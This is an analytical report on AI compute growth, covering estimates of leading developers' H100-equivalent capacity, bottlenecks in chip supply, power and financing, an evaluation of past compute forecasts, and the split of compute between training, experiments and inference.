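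Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* converts power into computing capacity by assuming that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, after a delay for installation. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so older chips remain in its total. With this method, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Its computing capacity grew about 4× a year while its power grew 3×, because newer chips do more work per watt.

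The table below gives Epoch AI's estimates for five developers at the end of 2025. The last column compares each median with the 16 million H100e that were probably running by then.

| Developer | Compute used (H100e) | 90% interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
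| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The intervals for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how much of each company's hardware goes to its AI lab. Both companies also run other AI systems, such as those that choose which posts and advertisements people see, and Google rents computing power to cloud customers.

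Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that compute spending was growing 3× a year at OpenAI and 4× a year at Anthropic. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

Revenue has kept pace so far. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) finds that the two companies' combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August.

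### The share-of-supply argument

Josh You of Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that the leading developers cannot keep growing this much faster than the industry. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 20% of the world's AI compute. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, then

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

The AI companies' share doubles to 40% in about two and a half years and reaches 80% in just under five. Soon afterwards they would be using every AI chip in the world, and could then grow only as fast as the industry.

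To sustain 4× growth beyond that point, the industry would have to grow 4× a year. With chips becoming 30% more cost-effective each year, capex would have to roughly triple annually. You expects AI capex of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Two years of tripling would raise it to about 9% of today's output. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated the economy.

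How long this takes depends heavily on the gap between the two growth rates, and both have changed since 2025:

| The two companies' growth | World's growth | Years from 20% to 40% | Years from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× a year | 3× a year | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 4× a year | 2.5× a year | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 3.3× a year | 2.5× a year | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 3× a year | 2.5× a year | 3.8 | 7.6 |

The original assumption that the total stock of computing triples each year now looks too high. If the stock grows 2.5× a year and developers continue to quadruple their computing, they would hold 80% of it in about three years. It is less certain that they will continue to quadruple. OpenAI has forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 GW, its power capacity would grow 2.5× a year from the end of 2025, and its computing perhaps 3.3× if efficiency improves as before. Spending figures don't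 settle whether developers will keep up that pace, because the price of renting a chip rose about 30% in early 2026, so each dollar bought less computing than the falling cost of hardware would suggest.

The starting share is uncertain too. By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic had 2.9 million H100e at the end of 2025. That is 18% of the total if 16 million were running, and 24% if 12 million were. Neither figure includes chips that cloud companies use to sell the two developers' models directly, which could add as much as 5 percentage points.

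Two companies seem unlikely to reach an 80% share in any case. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute and Meta about a tenth, and both are building competing models. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, where American developers probably couldn't use much of it. The two companies' share may therefore stop growing well before 80%. If the compute of all five leading developers grows 4× a year while the world's grows 2.5×, their combined share would rise from 38% to 80% in about a year and a half.

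Developers can still expand by taking over chips that others already use. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. The deal increased Anthropic's share of world compute but required no new chips.

The stock of compute would keep growing after capex reached the limit. When a stock has been growing 2.5× a year, the latest year's additions make up 60% of it. If capex then stayed flat and chips kept improving 30% a year, the stock would still grow 1.8× in the next year and 1.6× in the year after.

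### What could slow or speed up supply

Packaging and memory, the limits on chip production in Epoch AI's 2024 forecast, were still the bottlenecks in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Processor production was not a bottleneck, so extra processor factories would have done little to increase the supply of finished chips that year.

Production can still rise quickly when supply chains expand and designs improve. *Broadcom TPU compute shipments doubled from Q2 to Q3 2026* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter than in the second, or roughly 800,000 chips. Their total computing power doubled because more of them were newer, faster models. One quarter can be misleading, but Nvidia's Rubin chips could give its sales a similar boost.

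Chips also need data centres with power. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft spent less than analysts expected in the third quarter, partly because other companies delivered data centre capacity late. Microsoft then lowered its 2026 capex forecast by $5 billion, although it still had more demand than it could supply.

Evidence on construction is mixed. Wood Mackenzie's *Newly added US data center capacity slows down considerably in Q4 2025* counts 241 GW of disclosed US projects at the end of 2025, up from 93 GW a year earlier, but only a third of the 241 GW was under active development. Uptime Institute's *US capacity growth stumbled in 2025* (2026) cites figures from the property company CBRE showing that capacity under construction in North America's main markets fell from 6.4 GW to 6 GW during 2025. These markets may exclude some of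 the largest AI sites, which companies have often built elsewhere. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years and that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

Longer construction times could slow growth even if money is plentiful. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors prefer to scale up in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and check the returns before paying for the next step. Larger projects take longer to build, so the steps become less frequent. Compute grows 3.2× a year if each tenfold step takes two years, but only 2.2× a year if each takes three. Developers can avoid some of this delay by starting the next project before they know the returns on the last one, at the risk of building capacity that nobody needs.

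Financing has become more pressing because the hyperscalers' capex has outgrown their income. Epoch AI found that their operating cash flow, the money their businesses generate before investment, was growing only 23% a year. In June 2026 it projected that capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter, but not until early 2027 at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and late 2027 at Meta. Fitzgerald reports that Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more than they took in during the third quarter of 2026, which was earlier than Epoch AI had projected for Google and Meta. Google's shortfall of $9.1 billion was partly due to a European fine and the cost of TPU systems that it planned to sell.

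The companies remain profitable and can raise money elsewhere. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* notes that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon sold bonds. Google has also committed to $924 billion of future purchases, which would make it hard to cut its spending suddenly.

AI developers with much less income have also borrowed heavily. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt for an Anthropic expansion announced when the company's annualised revenue was below $9 billion. In the largest deal, investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a separate company, which buys TPU systems drawing just over 1 GW and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the systems, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of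 this protected debt pays 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion is unprotected and repaid last, and it pays 8.5%.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to limit compute growth in the near term. This conclusion is well supported as long as suppliers are willing to share the risk, but the amounts are rising fast. Broadcom and the lenders want to finance more than 20 GW through 2028 in the same way. At the price of the first deal, that would require close to $700 billion for computing systems alone. Suppliers would be guaranteeing debts whose repayment depends on the continued growth of a few customers, so a fall in AI revenue could reduce lending and chip sales at the same time.

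Deliberate limits on AI could also reduce investment. In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. Transformer reported in December that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Neither proposal is in force. Both concern capabilities, so companies could keep buying chips for inference. But slower progress might give them less reason to build larger training clusters. Fitzgerald's forecast of $1 trillion for 2027 assumes no serious "pacing" of this kind.

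### From slower compute growth to slower progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a slowdown in compute would delay more capable AI. It measures capability by time horizon, a metric from the research organisation METR. A system's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

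In their model, time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency improves through experiments, which also need compute, though ideas may become harder to find. If training and experiments keep constant shares of R&D compute, the model leads to a simple relationship:

growth of time horizon = c × growth of R&D compute

Here c is a constant and both growth rates are logarithmic, so halving the growth rate means going from 4× a year to 2×, which would lengthen the doubling time from 7 months to 14. If a developer could no longer increase its share and its growth fell from 4× to 2.5× a year, the doubling time would rise to about 10.6 months.

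Whitfill and colleagues applied the relationship to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. Systems would then reach a one-month time horizon in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend suggests. If the systems had to succeed 80% of the time instead of half, they would reach that milestone seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins.

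To check the model, the researchers compared language models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family uses the same training methods throughout, so differences in time horizon should come mainly from compute. A single slope on logarithmic scales explained 91% of the variation within the groups, and 95% after the researchers corrected for inefficient combinations of model size and data. The largest language models fell slightly below the line, which may mean that extra compute has diminishing returns. In a version of the model that allows for this, the delay to a one-week time horizon grows from two years to seven.

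The main dispute is whether compute is what limits research. The model assumes that more researchers, human or AI, would not speed up algorithmic progress without more compute for experiments. Growth in the number of human researchers changes the result little. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6× a year, halving compute growth would reduce time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their forecast would fail if AI systems could accelerate AI research without a matching increase in compute.

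Time horizons have grown faster in 2026 than the proportional relationship predicts. METR reported in November that they were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly 10× a year. In the data up to 2025, OpenAI's R&D compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, so the model would require R&D compute to grow about 10× a year too. OpenAI's spending on compute is growing only 3× a year. Better training methods or AI's contribution to research could explain the difference, and either would make the projected delays too long. A compute slowdown could still hold back progress, but the data up to 2025 are no longer a reliable basis for estimating by how much.

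## How dated compute forecasts compare with what happened

Few published forecasts of AI compute give both a quantity and a date, and many of those dates are still in the future. Enough dates have passed to compare three forecasting methods: extending trends, relying on companies' plans and using expert judgement.

### The forecasts

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the oldest of these forecasts in June 2024, in the *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* section of *Situational Awareness*. He started with the cluster that trained GPT-4 in 2022, which had about 10,000 H100e and cost $500 million, and assumed growth of half an order of magnitude (3.2×) a year, the trend in training compute. At that rate, the largest training cluster would have about 1 million H100e in 2026, draw 1 GW and cost tens of billions of dollars. By 2028 it would have ten times as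 much compute and draw ten times as much power. He guessed that total AI investment would grow more slowly, about 2× a year, from roughly $150 billion in 2024 to $500 billion in 2026.

A more detailed forecast accompanied AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress from April 2025. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) multiplied expected improvements in chips (1.35× a year) by expected growth in chip production (1.65× a year) to project that the world's stock of AI compute would grow about 2.25× a year and reach 100 million H100e by the end of 2027. Dean expected the leading AI company, with OpenAI as the example, to increase its share of that stock from 5% to 20% over three years, so its own compute would grow 3.4× a year. Its revenue and costs would each grow about 3× a year, and it would use about 10 GW of power by December 2027.

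In February 2026, Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* extended the 70% annual growth trend in the five hyperscalers' capex to get $770 billion for 2026. That figure includes new finance leases (long leases that accountants treat much like purchases). Company statements and analysts' projections at the time pointed to slower growth.

The table compares these forecasts, and several by companies and analysts, with the outcomes so far.

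| Forecast | Quantity | Forecast value | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Largest cluster, 2026 | about 1 million H100e | about 1.5 million |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | AI chips shipped in 2026 | tens of millions of H100e | about 33 million |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | AI investment in 2026 | about $500 billion | about $540 billion from four companies alone |
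| AI 2027, April 2025 | World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million H100e | about 53 million |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | Leader's share, end of 2025 | about 9% | 10–15% |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | Leader's compute, end of 2025 | about 1.6 million H100e | 1.7 million |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | Leader's compute costs | $16 billion in 2025, $40 billion in 2026 | about $16 billion, then about $50 billion |
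| AI 2027, April 2025 | Leader's revenue | $14 billion in 2025, $45 billion in 2026 | $13 billion, then about $36 billion |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | Largest training run by February 2026 | 4 × 10^27 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 (largest known) |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | Leader's power, December 2027 | about 10 GW | 1.9 GW at end of 2025; "low double-digit" GW planned for 2027 |
| Capex trend, February 2026 | Five hyperscalers, first quarter of 2026 | $155.1 billion | $156.1 billion |
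| Capex trend, February 2026 | Five hyperscalers, 2026 | $770 billion | about $820 billion |
| Company guidance, January 2026 | Four hyperscalers, 2026 | at least $640 billion | $720–740 billion |
| Analysts' consensus, January 2026 | AI capital spending, 2026 | about $485 billion | consensus of about $730 billion by July |
| OpenAI's internal target | Its revenue in 2025 | $10 billion | $13 billion |
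| OpenAI, February 2026 | Its compute spending to 2030 | about $600 billion | too early; OpenAI has since raised its projection |

Some of the 2026 outcomes are estimates because the year isn't over. The stock will reach 53 million H100e if additions grow 2.5× this year, and the 33 million shipped is the increase from 20 million. Silicon Canals calculates the $540 billion as about 75% of the four largest hyperscalers' planned capex, based on an estimate of the share that pays for AI.

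The $820 billion combines two sources. Fitzgerald reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $515 billion in the first three quarters, which implies about $133 billion in the first quarter. Epoch AI's figure for that quarter is $23 billion higher because it includes Oracle and uses different accounting. If the gap stays the same each quarter, the companies' guidance implies roughly $820 billion for the year.

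### Errors in level and errors in growth

A forecaster can be wrong about how large a quantity is at the start, how fast it grows, or both:

forecast ÷ outcome = starting error × (forecast growth ÷ actual growth)

An overestimate of the starting stock can offset an underestimate of growth for a while, as happened in the AI 2027 forecast of the world's compute. Dean estimated the stock at 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that the stock tripled in 2025 to 20 million, which implies a starting point of about 6.7 million. Dean's starting figure was therefore about 27% too high, but the forecast growth for 2025 was 2.1× instead of 3×, so the forecast for the end of 2025 was only about 10% too low.

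The error in growth kept accumulating, and the forecast for the end of 2026 looks about 25% too low. If additions keep growing 2.5× a year, the stock will pass 100 million H100e around September 2027, only about four months earlier than Dean expected.

Dean's errors on OpenAI's compute also offset each other. Dean's estimate for the end of 2024, 460,000 H100e, was 19% above Epoch AI's later figure of 386,000. OpenAI then grew about 4.5× in 2025, faster than Dean expected, so the forecast for the end of 2025 was about 7% too low.

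Dean's forecast started from nearly correct levels of OpenAI's revenue and compute costs but got their growth rates wrong. Dean expected revenue to grow 3.2× in 2026 and compute costs 2.5×. On current figures, revenue will grow about 2.8× and compute costs about 3.1×. Each error is moderate, but their combined effect is large. The forecast had OpenAI's 2026 revenue more than covering its compute costs, but OpenAI is spending about $1.40 on compute for every dollar of revenue.

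Dean also expected the leading company's annualised revenue to reach $50 billion by the end of 2026. The accuracy of that forecast depends on which company counts as the leader. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at over $65 billion in September and OpenAI's at over $40 billion in July, though the two companies count revenue differently. Extending a trend of doubling every six months, Aschenbrenner suggested that a large technology company could reach $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had reached that level by then.

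Aschenbrenner's forecast for the largest cluster has been close on both size and growth. Counting from August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training, his trend implies about 460,000 H100e at the end of 2025 and 1.5 million in December 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's New Carlisle site had around 500,000 at the end of 2025, and it now puts Colossus 2 at 1.5 million. The match is this close partly by luck, because the starting figure was a round number.

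### Money, power and computing

Dean's forecast for 2026 was close on the amount of computing but much too low on its price. Dean expected the leading company to use an average of 4 million H100e in 2026 for $40 billion, or $10,000 per H100e for the year. If OpenAI's capacity grows between three and four times during 2026, it will average 3.2 to 3.8 million H100e. At a total of $50 billion, each would cost about $13,000 to $16,000. Dean had assumed that computing per dollar would keep improving quickly, but rental prices rose in early 2026.

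Hardware forecasts have also been more accurate than forecasts of what developers would do with the hardware. Dean assumed that the leading company would put about 40% of its compute into one training effort at a time, which implied a run of 10^27 FLOP by May 2025 and another of 4 × 10^27 by February 2026. The second is eight times the size of the largest known run, which trained Grok 4. OpenAI had roughly the computing capacity that Dean expected, so Dean most likely overestimated the share that went into a single model. But OpenAI doesn't publish its training compute, so a larger run could exist.

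Aschenbrenner may have underestimated how much computing a large site could provide in later years. Using newer data, Epoch AI found that a data centre of the size expected for about 2028 could train a model around ten times larger than Aschenbrenner estimated.

Converting between power and compute is another possible source of error. Dean's forecast for December 2027 combines about 10 GW with 15 to 20 million H100e, which implies 500 to 670 watts per H100e. OpenAI's data centres averaged about 1,100 watts per H100e at the end of 2025, down from 1,900 two years earlier. If efficiency keeps improving at that rate, 10 GW would support about 16 million H100e in December 2027.

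OpenAI is on course to reach 10 GW by the end of 2027 if it carries out its plans. It would need to grow 2.3× a year from the end of 2025, which is slower than its recent tripling. Outside forecasts cited by Epoch AI give OpenAI and Anthropic 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026. Going from 5.5 GW to 10 GW would then take 1.8× growth in 2027. These figures are projections, and late construction could easily delay 10 GW until 2028.

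### OpenAI's changing projections

OpenAI repeatedly changed its projection of total compute spending through 2030 during 2026. In February it told investors it expected to spend about $600 billion, which it presented as a moderation of its plans. Parekh mentions a figure of $665 billion from earlier in the year. *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) reports an increase to $750 billion in July. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports that a presentation OpenAI prepared the same month gives about $856 billion.

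The last figure is 43% above the February one, but Stan notes that it covers "computing power and infrastructure", while OpenAI described the earlier figure as compute. Part of the increase may come from this broader definition. The 25% increase from $600 billion to $750 billion is probably the fairer comparison. Over the same few months, OpenAI reduced its estimate of the cash it would burn by 2030 from about $305 billion to $278 billion. Both changes are possible because partners are financing much of the construction.

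These totals imply much slower growth than OpenAI has had so far. Suppose it spends $50 billion in 2026 and its spending then grows at a constant rate:

| Total for 2026 to 2030 | Growth per year after 2026 |
|---|---|
| $600 billion | 1.45× |
| $750 billion | 1.57× |
| $856 billion | 1.64× |

OpenAI's compute spending roughly tripled in 2026, so even the highest projection includes a sharp slowdown. The slowdown might not begin immediately, since the 2025 projection that Whitfill and colleagues used put it after about 2028.

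It is too early to score any of these projections, because 2026 accounts for less than a tenth of even the smallest total. The only internal target whose date has passed is OpenAI's revenue for 2025. OpenAI aimed for $10 billion and took in $13.07 billion, according to *OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on its audited accounts.

Anthropic has revised its plans even more. In late 2025 it told investors it would spend $180 billion renting servers through 2029. By September 2026 it had signed deals worth up to $517 billion, although some of them run past 2029.

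### Trends, company plans and expert judgement

Capital spending in 2026 allows the most direct comparison of the three methods, because forecasters used them all at about the same time. Epoch AI's trend will probably be about 6% too low. The companies' own guidance in January was about 12% below their current plans, and analysts' consensus was about a third below its July level. FactSet (2026) found that analysts repeatedly raised their estimates as companies raised their guidance, and that the expected peak in spending growth kept moving later.

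Epoch AI's best result came from a forecast that was fairly easy to make. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that actual spending in the first quarter was within 1% of its February projection. A forecaster who assumed no growth from the previous quarter's $140.6 billion would have been only 10% too low, so the full-year forecast is a better test.

Extrapolation was much less accurate for training runs, where developers could respond to a new method by using their compute differently. Total capital spending is probably easier to extrapolate because it combines the decisions of several companies, which often commit to purchases long in advance.

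Dean's forecast is an example of expert judgement making a projection less accurate. Dean correctly expected packaging and high-bandwidth memory to limit chip production, as Epoch AI confirmed for 2025. Suppliers planned to expand capacity by about 1.6× a year. Dean expected them to beat those plans and double capacity each year, but lowered the forecast to 1.65× because newer chips would be harder to make. Without that reduction, Dean would have forecast that additions would grow 2 × 1.35 = 2.7× a year, the same rate Epoch AI measured for 2025.

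The methods' projections diverge much more from 2027. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows that analysts expect about $1.1 trillion of capex in 2027 and almost no growth over the following three years. Goldman Sachs expects four companies to invest more than $5 trillion through the end of the decade, according to investingLive (2026). Growth of 70% a year from $770 billion would bring annual capex to $2.2 trillion in 2028, close to Aschenbrenner's $2 trillion for all AI investment. Epoch AI's 2030 ceilings for training runs cannot be checked for several years.

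The table has far fewer independent cases than rows. Most of the forecasts concern the same investment boom, and OpenAI's spending is part of the hyperscalers' reason to invest. Cautious forecasts look too low because of the boom, and most of these forecasts would have looked too high in a slump. The evidence overlaps too, since Dean took the 1.35× improvement in chips from Epoch AI, whose estimates supply most of the outcomes for computing. An error in how Epoch AI measures chips could therefore affect both the forecast and its score.

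## How compute is divided between training, experiments and inference

An accurate forecast of a developer's total compute isn't enough to predict how much of it will serve customers. Most AI chips can both train models and run them, so the developer decides how many to use for each and can change the split after it has the chips. For example, if two developers each have 2 million H100e and one uses a quarter for inference while the other uses three quarters, the second has three times as much compute for serving customers.

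Developers have less freedom over how they divide compute in the short run. Anthropic typically contracts for compute 12 to 18 months ahead, according to *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026), which examines the company's stock market filing. If demand then grows faster than expected, Anthropic has to take chips from research, rent more at short notice or limit what it sells. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $5 billion on short-term compute, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts.

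### An argument for comparable shares

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, by Ege Erdil, argues that developers should devote similar amounts of compute to training and inference. Erdil starts from the apparent coincidence that the two already seemed similar in early 2024, when Sam Altman put OpenAI's output at about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Training takes about three times as much compute per token as inference, so generating 36 trillion tokens took about as much compute as training a model on 12 trillion. Developers were then training models on roughly 10 trillion tokens.

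Erdil's explanation is that developers can substitute inference compute for training compute, or vice versa. They can train a small model on more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends, which takes more compute during training but less for each token at inference. Epoch AI lists distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a more capable one, as another way to reduce inference compute by training more. Developers can also use more inference to make up for less training, by having a weaker model reason for longer or make several attempts and keep the best.

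Suppose that multiplying training compute by 10^β lets a developer divide inference compute by 10^α without changing performance. If the developer starts with training compute T and inference compute I, and moves a distance t along this trade-off, its total compute is

C(t) = T × 10^(βt) + I × 10^(−αt)

If T and I already give the lowest total, the slope of C must be zero at t = 0. Leaving out a common factor of ln 10, this means

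βT − αI = 0

The cheapest split is therefore

training share = α / (α + β)

inference share = β / (α + β)

When α and β are equal, each share is half. For example, if a developer that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference used ten times as much for training, it would need only a tenth as much for inference, and its total would fall from 101 units to 20.

The shares change slowly as the rate of exchange changes:

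| Effect of ten times more training on inference compute | Training share | Inference share |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by a factor of 1.26 | 9% | 91% |
| Falls by a factor of 3.2 | 33% | 67% |
| Falls by a factor of 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Falls by a factor of 100 | 67% | 33% |

Inference would use ten times as much compute as training only if a tenfold increase in training compute saved just a fifth or so of inference compute. Erdil takes the actual rates at which one can be traded for the other from a 2023 Epoch AI review by Villalobos and Atkinson. Training small models for longer can save up to 0.7 orders of magnitude of inference compute for 1.2 orders of magnitude more training compute, which would give inference 63% of the total. For repeated attempts at tasks whose answers are easy to check, 6 orders of magnitude more inference compute can replace 3 of training compute, which would give inference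 33%. These percentages assume that each technique's average rate over its whole range also holds at the point where a developer operates.

More users therefore don't by themselves change the best split. If α and β are equal and use grows a hundredfold, the developer should use ten times as much compute for training and a tenth as much for each request, so total inference compute also grows tenfold. Inference's share would rise only until the developer could train a model suited to the new demand.

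The argument gives only a rough range, though, because moderate departures from the best split require little extra compute. With α and β equal, a developer that uses three times as much compute for one activity as for the other needs only 15% more in total than with an even split. At ten to one, it needs 74% more. Competition would therefore strongly discourage a split of a hundred to one, but not one of three to one.

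The derivation also assumes that developers know future demand and that an operation costs the same in training and inference. In practice, inference may depend more on memory speed, and compute bought later is usually cheaper. Erdil considers these minor problems. The argument is most likely to fail if developers can no longer reduce inference compute by using more compute in training. A developer at that limit may still need most of its compute for inference. This is plausible, since inference over a model's lifetime often takes far more compute than training, according to the 2023 review.

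The split in any given year also depends on how fast compute is growing, because models are trained before they are used. Suppose a developer's compute triples each year, and each model serves customers in the year after its training. If each model used equal compute for training and inference over its life, the developer would use three times as much compute for training as for inference in any single year, giving inference a 25% share. If growth slowed to 1.5× a year, inference's share would rise to 40%, even with the same split for each model. OpenAI's spending projections imply a slowdown to about that rate after 2026.

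### Measured splits

The best-documented split is OpenAI's for 2024. Documents the company showed investors listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so OpenAI would have spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024 and $5 billion on training and research compute combined. The documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter were projections.

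Evidence for 2025 is less consistent:

| Developer and year | R&D compute | Inference compute | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025, Epoch AI's estimate | about half | about half | about 50% |
| OpenAI, 2025, payments to Microsoft only | $10.6 billion | $6.05 billion | 36% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |

Epoch AI bases the even split on reported figures. *OpenAI, adding it up*, by capefearadvisors, summarises audited accounts that show OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. OpenAI recorded $10.59 billion of these payments as research and development and $6.05 billion as cost of revenue. These categories correspond only loosely to R&D compute and inference, and they leave out what OpenAI paid other cloud companies. Another Epoch AI analysis uses 40% for inference. An inference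 share of 36% to 50% seems reasonable for 2025, up from 26% in 2024. The Anthropic figures, which Epoch AI took from press reports, fall in the same range.

OpenAI's full accounts don't show how its compute is divided between training, experiments and inference, because they combine computing with salaries and other costs. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) gives $19.18 billion for research and development and $7.5 billion for cost of revenue in 2025. Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* gives $7.81 billion and $2.65 billion for the same categories in 2024.

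All these figures probably understate how much computing runs OpenAI's models, because Microsoft also sells access to them from its own data centres. Epoch AI estimates that this might add about 25% to OpenAI's total. Because all of the added computing is inference, including it would raise inference's share for 2025 from 36–50% to about 49–60%.

Estimates based on a single cluster can be misleading. Willison (2024) quotes a July 2024 estimate of $4 billion for OpenAI's inference costs, more than twice the figure in the investor documents. The estimate came from someone familiar with a group of servers that OpenAI rented from Microsoft, where more than 80% of the chips were running ChatGPT. OpenAI's other clusters could have had a very different mix of uses.

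#### How much goes to final training runs

Experiments, data generation and unreleased models take most R&D compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending to list their shares in Hong Kong.

| Developer | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
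|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

To estimate the cost of the Chinese companies' final runs, Denain and Wu converted FLOP into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it reaches, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. For example, suppose a run of 10^25 FLOP uses chips with a peak of about 10^15 operations per second, at 25% utilisation. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, the run costs about $22 million. Denain and Wu matched each spending period to models released one quarter later, because developers pay for a model's computing before they release it.

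GPT-4.5 accounted for most of the cost of OpenAI's final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values in the middle of those ranges give about $390 million.

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models' training costs, MiniMax's share would be 12.2%, close to the other two companies' shares, but this is probably too low because the total still includes research on those models. MiniMax's higher share would fit the idea that companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can copy what has worked for others. Z.ai's share doesn't fit it, and three companies are too few to show whether the idea is right.

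Final training runs take a larger share of FLOP than of spending. Chips often sit idle during experiments while researchers fix errors or wait for the next job, but developers try to keep them busy throughout a final run. A forecaster who applies a 10% spending share to a company's total FLOP would therefore probably underestimate the FLOP used in its final runs.

The OpenAI figures for 2024 also give a weak test of Erdil's argument. OpenAI spent almost four times as much on inference as on final training runs, but about a third as much as on all R&D compute. Both ratios are within a factor of ten, as Erdil predicted. Counting all R&D compute is reasonable, because experiments can lead to models that are cheaper to run, but the argument includes no rule for which R&D spending to count.

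#### Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic's filing shows how quickly the company is growing, but not how it divides its compute among training, experiments and inference. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports compute costs of $5.6 billion and revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter. In the third quarter, compute and infrastructure cost nearly $10 billion and revenue was $17 billion. Sacra points out that this spending covers more than serving customers, so nobody can calculate a gross margin from it. Strauss and O'Reilly add that the filing gives neither the number of tokens Anthropic processed for customers nor the cost per token.

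Inference's share of Anthropic's compute bill depends heavily on the missing margin. If serving customers cost Anthropic half its revenue in the third quarter, inference would have taken about $8.5 billion, or 85% of the bill. If it cost a quarter of revenue, inference would have taken 43%. Even this range is uncertain, because more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic's own costs may not include some of the computing behind those sales.

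### What changes the split and what blurs it

Rising use is the simplest reason for inference's share of compute to grow. A model's inference compute matches its training compute once it has processed about three times as many tokens as it was trained on. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so it would reach that point after about 45 trillion. Meta's employees alone used 60 trillion tokens in one month of 2026, although many were probably cached and took much less computing.

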